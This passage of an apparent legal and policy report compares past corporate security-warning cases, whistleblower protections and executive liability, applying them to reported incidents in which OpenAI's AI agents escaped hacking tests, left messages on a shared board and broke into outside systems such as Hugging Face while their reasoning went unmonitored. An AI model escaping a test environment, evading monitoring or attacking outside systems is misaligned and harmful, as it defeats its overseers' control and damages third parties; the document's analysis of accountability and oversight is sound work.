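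The remedies suggest that the FTC had internal warnings in mind. Equifax had to set up a process, run by a senior manager, for employees to complain about its security, with clear steps for reviewing complaints and escalating them. It also had to explain the process in annual staff training, and the security programme must run for twenty years. A settlement can therefore address a problem that nobody has proved. California could ask for a similar process at OpenAI.

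Equifax's investors alleged that the company and four of its executives had misled them about its security. Under federal securities law they had to prove an intention to deceive or severe recklessness (scienter), not just carelessness. They relied heavily on warnings from three firms. The accounting firm KPMG had criticised Equifax's handling of encryption keys in 2014, its competitor Deloitte had found inadequate patching in 2016, and the security company Mandiant had called Equifax's defences grossly inadequate in early 2017.

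Judge Thomas Thrash of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia considered each executive separately in his January 2019 opinion, *In re Equifax Inc. Securities Litigation*. He let the claims against Richard Smith, the former chief executive, proceed because Smith had allegedly overseen the Mandiant review personally and had then continued to praise Equifax's security. The defendants objected that Smith might have disagreed with Mandiant, but Thrash held that the investors did not need to show that Smith agreed, because he knew what the experts had told him when he made the statements.

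Thrash dismissed the claims against the finance chief, the head of the payroll-data business and the head of investor relations. The investors had alleged only that "management" received the warnings, and he would not assume that this included these three. He wanted to know "which defendant knew what, how they knew it, or when". He contrasted the case with a 2006 ruling about ChoicePoint, a data broker, whose employees had allegedly warned each of the executives in person.

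The New York Times's account of the OpenAI emails has the same weakness, because it describes the recipients as "top executives", which is no more specific than "management". The comparison is only partial, because investors alleging fraud in federal court must set out detailed facts before they can demand documents, while a claimant alleging negligence in state court can usually begin with less and learn the names in discovery.

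Thrash also considered earlier, smaller breaches at Equifax. The company argued that it could not have taken these as a warning because the hackers had used other methods. He disagreed, finding that the same poor login checks and network monitoring had led to all of the breaches. OpenAI can make a similar argument about its agents' escapes in May and June, because the agents took a different route in July. Under Thrash's approach, that difference would matter less than a shared weakness, such as the lack of monitoring.

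His ruling was only preliminary, and Equifax paid $149 million to end the suit, according to Bloomberg Law's *Equifax, Investors Get Final OK of $149 Million Hack Settlement* (2020).

### Capital One

Capital One disclosed in July 2019 that a hacker had obtained data on up to 106 million customers and applicants. The hacker, a former employee of Amazon, whose cloud service the bank used, had got in through a misconfigured firewall. The following month the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that the bank's staff had raised concerns before the breach.

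According to Computing's *Capital One management was alerted by staff of multiple security issues*, which summarised the report, members of Capital One's cybersecurity team believed that understaffing had led the bank to neglect routine measures, and they had told internal auditors and senior executives. The team had reportedly lost a third of its staff in 2018. Gizmodo Australia reported that the bank had also bought software to help detect break-ins more than a year before but had not yet installed it. Benzinga's *Capital One Cyberbreach A Result Of High Turnover* adds that the board discussed understaffing.

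Except for the one about uninstalled software, these warnings were general, and nobody has reported one that identified the faulty firewall. They are still relevant because the understaffed unit was responsible for checking firewall settings, and a team that loses a third of its members is more likely to miss a bad setting. The bank's lawyers could reply that well-staffed teams also misconfigure firewalls.

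After the breach, Capital One moved its chief information security officer, Michael Johnson, to an advisory role. At least a dozen experienced security employees left, many of them frustrated that Johnson and other executives had not fully dealt with lapses they had reported, according to a summary in American Banker's *Daley reunites with Scharf at Wells; Capital One demotes cybersecurity chief*.

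In August 2020 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the federal agency that supervises national banks, fined Capital One $80 million. In the *Consent Order* (2020) imposing the fine, the OCC found that the bank had moved its computing to the cloud without properly assessing the risks. It also found that "for certain concerns raised by internal audit" the board had failed to hold management accountable. The bank neither admitted nor denied the findings.

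In this case, the OCC gave the bank's failure to act on a warning as one of its reasons for the penalty. The warning came from the bank's formal audit process, and the order does not mention turnover, the uninstalled software or complaints from the security team. Staff reportedly spoke to the auditors, so some of the auditors' concerns may have come from the security team, but the OCC did not say where they originated. It also criticised the auditors for missing numerous weaknesses and for not clearly reporting the ones they found to the board's audit committee.

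The OCC (2020) said in its press release that it fined the bank for poor risk assessment and for failing to correct the deficiencies in good time. The second reason depends on notice, because a company can only be slow to correct a fault that it knows about or should know about. The agency gave the bank credit for how it had notified customers and put things right. It did not divide the $80 million between the two reasons, so it is unclear how much was for ignoring the auditors.

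To deal with future warnings, a companion order from the OCC required management to explain to the board why it had not promptly resolved important risks in the cloud systems, regardless of whether the bank's own people or outsiders had identified them. A committee with a majority of outside directors had to meet at least quarterly to check progress. The OCC ended its supervision under the 2020 action in 2022.

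The OCC could do this because it already supervised the bank. It could examine Capital One's internal audit files without suing, and it had to show only unsafe or unsound practices, not customer losses. No American agency has comparable powers over AI developers. California had to subpoena OpenAI, and then sue it, to seek similar records. Capital One's customers also sued and won access to Mandiant's report on the breach, and the bank settled their claims for $190 million without admitting liability.

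### SolarWinds and Timothy Brown

In December 2020 SolarWinds, a Texas company that sells network management software, learned that hackers had hidden malicious code in its updates. The US government blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service. About 18,000 customers had downloaded the affected versions, and the hackers chose a much smaller number of them to spy on, including federal agencies.

The SEC, which regulates what companies tell investors, sued SolarWinds and its security chief, Timothy Brown, in October 2023. SolarWinds had published a "Security Statement" on its website that described strong passwords and strict limits on employees' access to its systems. The SEC contrasted this with what employees had said internally. In 2018 an engineer warned in a presentation, which Brown allegedly saw, that the company's set-up for remote access was "not very secure". Brown's presentations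 in 2018 and 2019 described the company's critical assets as very vulnerable and access to important systems as inappropriate.

Those presentations were partly warnings to Brown's superiors, which a security chief ought to give, but the SEC cited them as proof that he knew the website was wrong. The warnings did not protect him because he was also allegedly responsible for publishing and promoting the statement they contradicted. An engineer at an AI developer who reports a missing safeguard and has no part in the company's public claims would not face this problem.

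On 18 July 2024 Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the case. The only surviving claims, against both the company and Brown, alleged that the Security Statement was materially false (Prager and Sarlitto, 2024, *Court Dismisses Most of SEC's Claims Against SolarWinds*). The internal messages were essential to these claims because the SEC used them to argue that the statement was false and that Brown knew it or was reckless. SolarWinds had written the statement for customers, but the judge held that it could still mislead investors because anyone could read it (Fenwick, *SEC v. SolarWinds*).

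The judge was much less receptive to the SEC's other uses of the messages. He rejected claims over press releases, blog posts and podcasts in which the company had praised its security in general terms, and over the risk warnings in its official filings. He also held that the law on "internal accounting controls" concerns financial accounting, so the SEC could not use it to regulate password security.

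One of the rejected claims concerned two customers' reports of suspicious activity in 2020. SolarWinds' staff had rated both reports below the level at which company rules required passing them on to the executives responsible for public disclosure. The SEC argued that the company's system for passing on such information was inadequate. Engelmayer rejected this, reasoning that a reasonable system can still produce mistakes and that two wrong ratings did not show a defective one. OpenAI could make the same argument about its leaders' claimed ignorance of the message board. A claimant would answer that agents had been leaving messages there since May, which gave staff more time and more chances to notice.

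The case never reached trial. On 20 November 2025 the SEC, SolarWinds and Brown jointly asked the court to end it, on terms that prevent the SEC from bringing the same claims again. The SEC, by then under new leadership, said it was exercising its discretion and that the decision did not necessarily reflect its position on any other case. SolarWinds had maintained throughout that the messages were quoted selectively and that its statement was accurate. SolarWinds' shareholders had separately sued its directors and lost.

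The surviving part of the 2024 ruling is useful to California because Engelmayer treated specific claims about passwords and access differently from general praise. An assurance that someone monitors every test would be a specific claim, and therefore riskier.

### Microsoft

Andrew Harris, an engineer who helped Microsoft's most sensitive customers after break-ins, said that in 2016 he had found a serious weakness in one of the company's sign-in products. The product, Active Directory Federation Services, let employees use many programs after logging in once. An intruder who had taken over a customer's sign-in server could forge credentials for anyone in the organisation and use them to enter its cloud accounts, leaving little trace. ProPublica, an American investigative news organisation, published his account in June 2024.

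Harris said he reported this to the Microsoft team that handles security flaws and to managers responsible for the product. The security team decided it was not urgent because an attacker would already need deep access to the customer's network. Harris then proposed, as a stopgap, advising customers to switch off a convenience feature. He said the managers objected that this would alert hackers and could hurt the company's chances of winning government cloud business. He privately warned some customers, including New York's police department, and left the company in August 2020.

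Four months later the public learned of the SolarWinds attack. The Russian hackers had used forged credentials of the kind Harris described to move from some victims' networks into their cloud email. Microsoft told ProPublica that it had reviewed the issue several times and that its assessment matched the industry's consensus. This defence is partly fair, because other security specialists knew of the technique by late 2017 and nobody had found a simple fix, but it does not explain why Microsoft did not tell customers about the stopgap.

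No court ruling or regulatory penalty over Harris's warnings is publicly known. A victim suing Microsoft would have struggled to prove causation, because the hackers got into the networks through SolarWinds and only then exploited the sign-in weakness. Microsoft's contracts would also have limited what customers could claim.

The US Cyber Safety Review Board's report from the spring of 2024, which people often connect with Harris's story, is about a different attack. In 2023 hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read the email of senior American officials, including the commerce secretary. The board, a group of government and industry experts, concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. The stolen key dated from 2016. Microsoft had stopped replacing old keys by hand in 2021, after the process caused an outage,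 and had not yet automated it.

The board did not examine Harris's warnings. President Biden had ordered it in 2021 to begin with the SolarWinds attack, but it never carried out that review. It also had no power to fine anybody or award compensation, and its conclusions would not bind a court, so their effect was political. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, accepted responsibility for every problem the board had identified in testimony to a congressional committee in June 2024, and the company tied part of its executives' pay to security. The Department of Homeland Security dismissed the board's members in January 2025. That September, Senator Ron Wyden asked the FTC to investigate Microsoft for negligence over an unrelated weakness that he blamed for a ransomware attack on a hospital chain.

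### Studies of internal reports and whistleblowers

Researchers have looked at larger numbers of companies because four well-known cases cannot show what usually happens after a warning. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), the accounting professors Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch used records from NAVEX Global, which runs reporting hotlines for employers. The records covered well over a million reports by employees at more than 900 American listed companies. Stubben and Welch compared how much each company's staff used the hotline with the lawsuits and settlements that followed.

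Companies with more internal reports had less legal trouble. An increase of one standard deviation in the volume of reports, a measure of the typical difference between companies, was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% less in settlements over three years. For example, if a company with ordinary hotline use paid $10 million in settlements, a similar company with heavier use would have paid about $8 million.

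This contradicts the common assumption that a company with many complaints must have many problems. Stubben and Welch argue that a busy hotline lets managers deal with trouble before it reaches a court. But good managers may encourage reports and also avoid lawsuits for other reasons, and the study could not fully separate the two explanations. The number of reports also doesn't show what a company did about any one of them, which is the issue at OpenAI. If its employees warned freely but executives did not act, the warnings would not have helped the company avoid lawsuits.

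A company may also receive no reports because its reporting system is broken. Eugene Soltes of Harvard Business School contacted the hotlines of about 250 companies with invented concerns, and in *Paper versus Practice* (2020) he reported that about a fifth had obstacles that would hinder a real employee. A developer that cites an empty complaints log in its defence should be ready to show that its hotline worked.

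Andrew Call, Gerald Martin, Nathan Sharp and Jaron Wilde (2018) studied a later stage, when the government is already punishing a company. They combined US government records of employees' allegations with enforcement actions for misleading financial reports. In cases that involved a whistleblower, companies and employees received higher penalties, executives received longer prison sentences, and the authorities began proceedings sooner than in cases without one.

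The two sets of results are compatible. Stubben and Welch counted complaints that employees made inside companies, most of which never became legal cases, while Call and his colleagues looked only at companies that the authorities had already decided to act against. An internal report can help a company avoid a case, and an insider who talks to the government can make an existing case worse for the company. The emails at OpenAI began as internal reports, but they could strengthen a case against it if the people who wrote them testify.

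Whistleblowers may supply evidence that leads to harsher punishment, or they may be more likely to come forward about the worst frauds, which would be punished harshly anyway. Call and his colleagues adjusted for the features of each case that they could measure, but they could not measure everything that a prosecutor knew. Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos (2021) instead studied the size of the incentive to report. They found that stronger financial rewards under the False Claims Act, which lets insiders sue on the government's behalf over fraud against it, led to more lawsuits and larger settlements. This makes it more plausible that insiders' information has an effect of its own.

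None of these studies isolates warnings about computer security. Hotlines receive complaints about harassment, theft and expenses as well as technical problems, and publishing misleading accounts is a different kind of wrong from failing to monitor a system. The percentages are therefore not a sound basis for estimating an AI developer's legal bills.

### Weighing the four cases

The warnings at these companies became public because something went wrong and somebody investigated. Nobody publishes a list of companies that ignored equally serious warnings and suffered no breach, or that prevented a breach by acting on them. The four cases therefore cannot show how often an ignored warning leads to a breach or a penalty.

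Companies with documented warnings may also be more diligent than those without them. Within about three years, Equifax had hired KPMG, Deloitte and Mandiant to look for faults, and its investors later used each report as evidence. A company that commissioned no reviews would have left much less evidence, though it might have been less safe. Counting only documented warnings can therefore make the more diligent company look worse. A fair assessment would compare what each company learned with what it then did, and would require a company that avoided learning about its faults to explain why.

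None of the four cases involved an AI developer, and outside hackers carried out every attack. An AI developer whose agents break out is both the source of the danger and the company best placed to watch it, so a warning about monitoring would probably count for more. But two of the four cases depended on specialised regulators and rules for banks and listed companies, which may not apply to a privately owned AI developer.

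| Case | What was the warning, and who gave it? | Who received it? | What did the company do? | What followed in law? | Did the outcome rely on the warning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equifax (2017) | Security team's patch notice; audits in 2014, 2015 and 2016; Mandiant's review in 2017 | More than 400 staff for the notice; allegedly the chief executive for Mandiant's review | Missed one portal, left audit concerns open | Settlement of at least $575 million; $149 million to investors | Not in the settlement's findings, though it required a complaints process. Yes in the ruling that kept the chief executive in the investors' suit |
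| Capital One (2019) | Internal auditors' concerns; reported staff complaints about turnover and uninstalled software | Board for the auditors' concerns; auditors and executives for the complaints | Too little, according to the OCC | $80 million penalty and an order to improve oversight | Yes for some of the auditors' concerns; the staff complaints do not appear |
| SolarWinds (2020) | Engineer's and security chief's presentations on weak access controls | Security chief and other managers | Kept the public Security Statement online | SEC suit, mostly dismissed in 2024 and dropped in 2025 | Yes for the one group of claims that survived; no final ruling |
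| Microsoft (2020) | Engineer's reports of a sign-in weakness from 2016 | Security response team and product managers | Rejected the proposed stopgap | No publicly known ruling or penalty | No; the 2024 review board examined a different attack |

In these cases, a warning carried the most legal weight when a formal process had recorded it, or when a named person had received it and then told the public something different. The OCC relied on audit concerns that had reached Capital One's board, and Judge Thrash relied on a review that Equifax's chief executive had allegedly supervised. Newspapers covered anonymous accounts of dissatisfied staff, but neither the OCC nor the FTC based a finding on them.

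Microsoft's case suggests that even a specific, early warning to the right people may have no legal effect if no claimant can connect it to a loss and no regulator acts on it. California, however, is already suing OpenAI.

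## Employees who warn, leave or are dismissed

The state will need witnesses as well as documents to win its suit. The two OpenAI employees who described their emails to the New York Times spoke anonymously, and whether they would testify by name depends partly on what the company could lawfully do to them afterwards. A California employer can dismiss most of its staff at any time and for almost any reason, so an employee who reports a security gap is safe only if a specific law forbids the employer from punishing them for it.

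### Laws that protect a report

SB 53 added protection for AI developers' staff to California's Labor Code. Under the text in Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1*, a frontier developer may not punish a "covered employee" for reporting a violation of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The report can be mistaken, as long as the employee had reasonable cause to believe it. It must go to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. The list does not include journalists or outside evaluators.

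A covered employee is one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, according to Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107*. The law defines these incidents slightly more broadly for employees than for company reports, because it includes a theft of model weights that causes only loss of property. An engineer who guards the weights may therefore qualify. The Institute for Law & AI thinks a court could read the definition of a covered employee to include anyone with some responsibility for information security, or only the few people who work on catastrophic risks. The definition excludes contractors, although developers often hire them to test models. Early drafts of the bill covered them, as San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* reported.

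SB 53 requires large developers, defined as those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. Covered employees can use it on a good-faith belief, but they are protected from punishment only if they meet the stricter standard of "reasonable cause". An employee could therefore use the channel correctly, be identified and punished, and have no claim under SB 53. The law does not expressly stop a company from trying to identify the sender, which is easier when only a small group may use the channel. In January 2026 the institute knew of only one developer, OpenAI, that publicly met the definition of a large developer.

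Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code is older and covers employees in every industry. It protects reports to a government agency, a superior or a colleague with authority to fix the problem, if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that somebody is breaking a law or regulation. Counsel Stack's *California § 1102.5* shows that the protection applies even when reporting violations is part of the employee's job. The section also protects people whom the employer wrongly suspects of reporting, according to CalChamber's *Whistleblower Protections*. In 2023 California's Supreme Court held that a report can be protected even if the boss already knew about the problem.

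Both laws make it easier for employees to prove why they were dismissed. Once an employee shows that their report contributed to the dismissal, the employer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway for legitimate reasons. Under SB 53, a judge can also order a temporary remedy, such as reinstatement, and must consider whether the dismissal has discouraged colleagues from speaking up. The state's penalty is only $10,000 per violation, so an employee's lawsuit is the larger threat to a developer.

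Federal securities laws protect a narrower group. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act covers employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud on investors, even if they tell only a manager. The Dodd-Frank Act offers double back pay, and rewards for information that leads to large penalties, but the US Supreme Court held in 2018 that it protects only people who have reported to the SEC. An SEC rule also bars both private and listed companies from obstructing anyone who wants to contact the agency about a possible violation. These laws would help an employee who reports that the company falsely told investors it monitors every test, but they would not cover a complaint about monitoring alone.

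The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive is broader. It protects contractors, former staff and job applicants who report breaches of EU law in listed fields, as well as relatives who might face retaliation at work. Since August 2026 it has covered breaches of the EU's AI Act. People can report directly to an authority, and can go public if nobody acts in time or the danger is imminent. California law does not expressly protect public disclosure even in those cases.

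No federal law specifically protects AI employees. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reported that the bill was still pending on 5 November. Grassley had tried in late September to pass it by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. Unless it passes before the present Congress ends in early January, the bill will lapse and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

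### An engineer reports poor monitoring

Suppose an engineer at a large California developer emails her manager that nobody is reading the agents' reasoning during a hacking test. She thinks the agents might escape the test and damage a few companies' systems, but she doesn't expect harm on the scale that SB 53 calls catastrophic. A month later the company dismisses her.

| Law | Does it cover her email? |
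|---|---|
| SB 53, reports of danger | No, because she does not believe that the danger is catastrophic |
| SB 53, reports of violations | Only if she has reason to think that the company is breaking its published safety framework or another SB 53 rule |
| Section 1102.5 | Only if she has reason to think that the gap breaks some law or regulation |
| Sarbanes-Oxley | Only if the company is listed and the email concerns misleading investors |
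| Dodd-Frank | No, because she did not write to the SEC |
| EU directive | Possibly, if she worked in the EU and could link the gap to a duty under the AI Act |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, if passed | Possibly, as a failure to respond to a specific danger to the public |

Her protection may depend on whether she adds that the company tells the public it supervises every test. She may then have reason to believe that it is breaking the Unfair Competition Law, and section 1102.5 would probably apply. An engineer who knows nothing about consumer law wouldn't think to write that, and it adds nothing to the warning. The two employees in the New York Times story may be in this position, because the paper's account of their emails mentions poor monitoring but not a broken law.

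Her position would improve after an accident, because she could more easily claim to have suspected a violation of an anti-hacking law once agents had entered another company's computers. The protection is therefore weakest when the warning could still prevent harm. The institute makes a similar criticism of SB 53, which does not protect someone who warns that a critical safety incident might happen.

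Companies can reasonably object to wider protection. Engineers disagree about precautions every day, and if every complaint were a protected report, an employer would risk a lawsuit whenever it dismissed an engineer. But other states set the threshold much lower than 50 deaths. New York protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if only one person might be hurt. A company there could still argue that damaged servers do not endanger public health or safety.

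### Leopold Aschenbrenner

OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024, after he sent its board the memo about foreign spies. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported that he and a colleague, Pavel Izmailov, had allegedly leaked information, though it was not clear what.

That June, Aschenbrenner told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the personnel department had formally warned him for sending the memo to the board, and that the company later told him the memo was a major reason for dismissing him. He said the supposed leak was a brainstorming document on safety that he had shared with three outside researchers after removing anything sensitive. OpenAI told the New York Times that his security concerns did not lead to his departure.

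He is not known to have sued, and he would have had a difficult case. SB 53 did not yet exist, and a memo about inadequate defences against spies does not necessarily report a violation of law. The federal bill fits his memo much better than any current law, because it would expressly protect reports of security failures that could let foreign entities acquire AI technology.

### Exit agreements and the "right to warn"

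A month after that dismissal, OpenAI's agreements with departing staff became public. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, had refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, risking nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts that OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Sam Altman said he had not known about the terms and was very sorry, according to The Decoder's *Whistleblowers urge swift SEC action against OpenAI's alleged employee silencing tactics*.

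In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that confidentiality agreements kept them from speaking, and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. SB 53 addresses part of that complaint by allowing covered employees to report a catastrophic danger even if it breaks no law.

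Whistleblowers also alleged in a complaint to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements made no exception for reports to the agency, required the company's consent before staff gave authorities confidential information, and made staff give up whistleblower rewards, according to Engadget's *OpenAI whistleblowers call for SEC probe into NDAs*. OpenAI replied that its policy protected lawful disclosures and that it had removed the non-disparagement terms. The SEC has not announced any penalty. If the allegations were true, the terms could have broken the SEC's whistleblower rule even if OpenAI never enforced them, because an employee who believes they are binding may stay silent.

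### Korbak, Wang and Balesni

In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive who had recently objected to a planned product. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody can prove retaliation in such a case. The burden of proof in California's laws is meant to make this easier, but only for employees who have first made a protected report.

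In the best-known case, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, around the start of October. The company had begun looking for the source of a leak after a press report on 1 September about the design of its latest model. A week before the dismissals, its security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones. According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, some of them had set messages to disappear in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher and one of the three people who investigated the Hugging Face attack.

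Korbak had been the technical contact for that investigation. He says OpenAI told him verbally that it was dismissing him for the way he had communicated with METR, the evaluation group. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quotes him as saying that "nothing was put in writing". Balesni, who had also worked on the investigation, says he had permission to discuss with Greenblatt a proposal to keep AI reasoning readable, and had removed company secrets from it. Wang says OpenAI told her that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says she had asked the company to remove her access almost a year earlier, and that she opened a sensitive email by mistake and reported it immediately. All three say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to outsiders, and Greenblatt denies leaking anything.

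OpenAI says the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. In its statement of 9 October, reprinted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said it had found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers described in their open letter. It has not said publicly what that breach was. A spokeswoman said Signal was not an approved channel, but that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals. She also said access to the executive's email was not in itself a problem. The Associated Press report in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives no further reason.

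If the three sued under California's whistleblower laws, their contacts with METR and Greenblatt would not count as protected reports, because neither is a government body or their superior. Their statements to colleagues inside OpenAI might count. Balesni had discussed his proposal with a board member and a senior executive, and Korbak had objected that METR was getting too little access. All three worked on safety, so the laws probably covered them. But they would have to show that they had reported a "specific and substantial" danger, and OpenAI would call the proposal one side of a research debate.

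The next issue would be OpenAI's reason for the dismissals. The company could point out that Wang signed a public letter about slowing AI development along with more than a thousand other people in the industry, and that it did not dismiss its other staff who signed. That would be fair evidence that the letter was not the cause. It would be weaker evidence that the work with outside investigators was not the cause, since Korbak and Balesni did that work and most signatories did not. OpenAI also had a legitimate reason to worry about disappearing messages, because state attorneys general had told it in August to preserve evidence about the attack. The internal investigation file would be the best evidence of whether that worry was its motive.

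Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, describes a letter of 29 October in which twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives asked Altman what the three had shared and why it justified dismissal. They requested answers by 13 November and noted that OpenAI had not mentioned the two employees' warnings about monitoring in its reply to an earlier letter. The letter does not oblige OpenAI to answer. None of the three had publicly filed a claim by early December, but that means little because employees usually have three years to sue under section 1102.5.

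### What a departure adds to a case

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, and his posts about it reached more than 100 million people overnight. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build superhuman AI, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about dangers of AI development* (2026). He did not identify a particular security gap, so a judge in a negligence case might exclude his view as a general opinion. A legislature can hear such opinions, and the New York City Council invited him to testify in October.

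Even many resignations prove little about a particular breach. Kokotajlo said in 2024 that roughly half of the 30 or so OpenAI staff working on the risks of highly advanced AI had left, but he described them as "individually giving up" and did not give everyone's reasons. People also leave for money, for a rival's offer or from exhaustion. Departures are better evidence when they empty the team responsible for the control that failed, as reportedly happened at Capital One.

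Former employees are useful mainly for what they saw. An engineer who was there can say who read an alert and how managers replied, and can confirm that an email is genuine. Opposing lawyers generally need the company's consent to interview its managers, but not its former staff. A confidentiality agreement does not excuse anyone from answering a subpoena. California complains that OpenAI gave thin answers to the state's subpoena, and a former employee could tell the state which systems and message threads to ask for.

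Korbak, Wang and Balesni's public statements are much weaker evidence, because a post written after dismissal cannot count as the company's own statement. The three would have to testify in person, and OpenAI would cross-examine them about why it dismissed them. If lawyers had directed part of the work on the Hugging Face attack, the company could also claim privilege over conversations with those lawyers.

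A retaliation claim does not depend on whether the company was negligent. A jury could decide that the hypothetical engineer's employer had monitored its test adequately and award nothing to outsiders harmed by the agents. It could still award the engineer lost pay if she had reasonable cause to suspect a violation and the company dismissed her for reporting it. A jury could also find the company negligent and reject her claim. A dismissal in October cannot prove that OpenAI was careless in July, though a jury may wonder why a company punished somebody for a complaint it considered baseless.

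### Secrecy, arbitration and motives

Section 1102.5 does not protect the disclosure of trade secrets, as Legalfina's *Section § 1101* notes, and warnings about AI systems often contain many of them. But a 2016 federal law gives immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. The immunity does not cover giving the same document to a journalist or an outside evaluator, or taking home files unrelated to the report.

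In July 2026 Apple sued OpenAI and two former Apple employees over alleged theft of trade secrets. OpenAI and the two former employees deny it and say that Apple relied on unauthorised monitoring of one man's personal messages, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI countersues Apple for stealing trade secrets*. Although the dispute is about competition rather than safety, it shows why departing staff need legal advice before copying anything.

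Many American employment contracts have clauses that send disputes to a private arbitrator. The employee then has no jury, and the public may never see the evidence, which makes the claim less useful to other victims of a breach. Federal law voids these clauses for Sarbanes-Oxley claims. The clauses also do not bind a regulator, which never agreed to them.

Defence lawyers will look for a former employee's personal motives, such as shares, a job at a rival or a wish for publicity. Aschenbrenner, for example, later founded an investment fund focused on AI. Protection under whistleblower laws depends mainly on what the employee had reason to believe, so a grudge does not automatically defeat a claim, but it may make a jury doubt the witness. Kokotajlo's willingness to lose his shares makes him more credible.

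### What a company should do with a warning

The employer should log the engineer's email the day it arrives, recording the date, the system, the gap she describes and the next test it might affect. The log should also include warnings that arrive by chat, in conversation or from outside researchers. If a warning comes through the anonymous channel, the log should leave out details that reveal the sender.

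One named person, other than the manager whose decision the engineer is criticising, should then be responsible for the problem and have authority to stop the test. At OpenAI, this person would have been responsible for connecting the alert of 27 June with the agents' message board. The Institute for Law & AI also warns that staff may avoid a channel run by the company's lawyers, who represent the company and not the employee.

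The owner should decide before the next run and write down the reasons, including the likely harm to outsiders, the cost of the fix and any temporary safeguard. If the owner rejects the fix because of cost or a release date, the decision should go to someone more senior. The quarterly reports to officers and directors under SB 53 need not go to anyone the employee accuses. However, they are too slow for a test that starts next week, so urgent warnings need a faster route.

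The engineer should hear what the company decided and why. SB 53 requires monthly updates to people who use the anonymous channel, and the EU directive requires an acknowledgement within seven days and feedback within three months. A company could reasonably follow the same timetable for every warning. The reply should also tell her which authorities she can contact if she disagrees. If a manager later wants to dismiss her, someone outside her reporting line should check and record the reason first.

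## Holding executives and directors personally liable

Suppose the engineer's manager rejects her fix, the test runs without a monitor, and the agents break into a hospital's computers. The hospital would normally sue the company, which has far more money than any of its staff. It could also sue the manager or the chief executive over what that person did or knew. Regulators and prosecutors have another reason to pursue individuals, because a large developer can treat a fine as a cost of doing business, while a chief executive would have to serve a prison sentence personally.

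### Taking part in the wrong

An executive or director who orders staff to do something careless can be personally liable for it. In the leading California case on directors, *Frances T. v. Village Green Owners Association* (1986), a woman in a Los Angeles condominium complex put up outdoor lights after a burglary because the grounds were dark. The board of the owners' association ignored her safety concern and ordered her to disconnect them, and that night an attacker raped and robbed her. The California Supreme Court let her sue the directors personally. It held that a director can be liable for approving a careless act, or for doing nothing about a hazard that the director controlled and should have known about. The claimant must also show that a sensible person with the same knowledge would have acted differently.

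An OpenAI executive who read the two employees' emails and put speed ahead of monitoring might meet that test. But California courts have mostly confined this kind of liability to physical injury. In 1970 the same court held an insurance agency liable for carelessly underpricing a policy, but refused to make its president pay for the insurer's loss. Hugging Face, whose loss was mostly financial, would therefore struggle to recover from an executive for negligence. A patient injured because the hospital's systems went down would have a better chance.

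In 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed claims that Mark Zuckerberg was personally liable for Meta's alleged concealment of risks to children. The judge reasoned that controlling a company is not enough to make an executive liable without facts about the executive's own part in the wrongdoing.

Consumer-protection law makes it easier to hold executives personally liable. In cases brought by the FTC, a court can issue an order against anyone who took part in an unfair or deceptive practice or had authority to control it. To make that person pay money, the FTC must usually also prove that they knew about the practice, were recklessly indifferent to the truth, or deliberately avoided learning it. Chief executives nearly always have the authority, so the dispute is usually about their knowledge, which a warning addressed to them may prove.

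### Drizly and James Cory Rellas

In 2018 an employee of Drizly, an American alcohol delivery service, posted credentials for its cloud account online, and outsiders used its servers to mine cryptocurrency. Two years later an intruder got into an executive's account on GitHub, a site where programmers store code, with a password the executive had reused elsewhere. The executive had needed the account for a one-day event in 2018, and nobody had closed it. The intruder found more credentials there and copied records on about 2.5 million people.

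The FTC brought a case against Drizly and its chief executive, James Cory Rellas. It alleged that the 2018 incident had alerted them to the problem, and that Rellas had hired senior people to run other departments but not security. It did not claim that he knew about the reused password.

The order, which became final in January 2023, imposed no fine. For ten years, it requires Rellas to set up a security programme at any business that collects data on more than 25,000 people if he is its majority owner, its chief executive or a senior officer responsible for security. This kind of order would suit the AI industry, where executives often leave one developer to found another.

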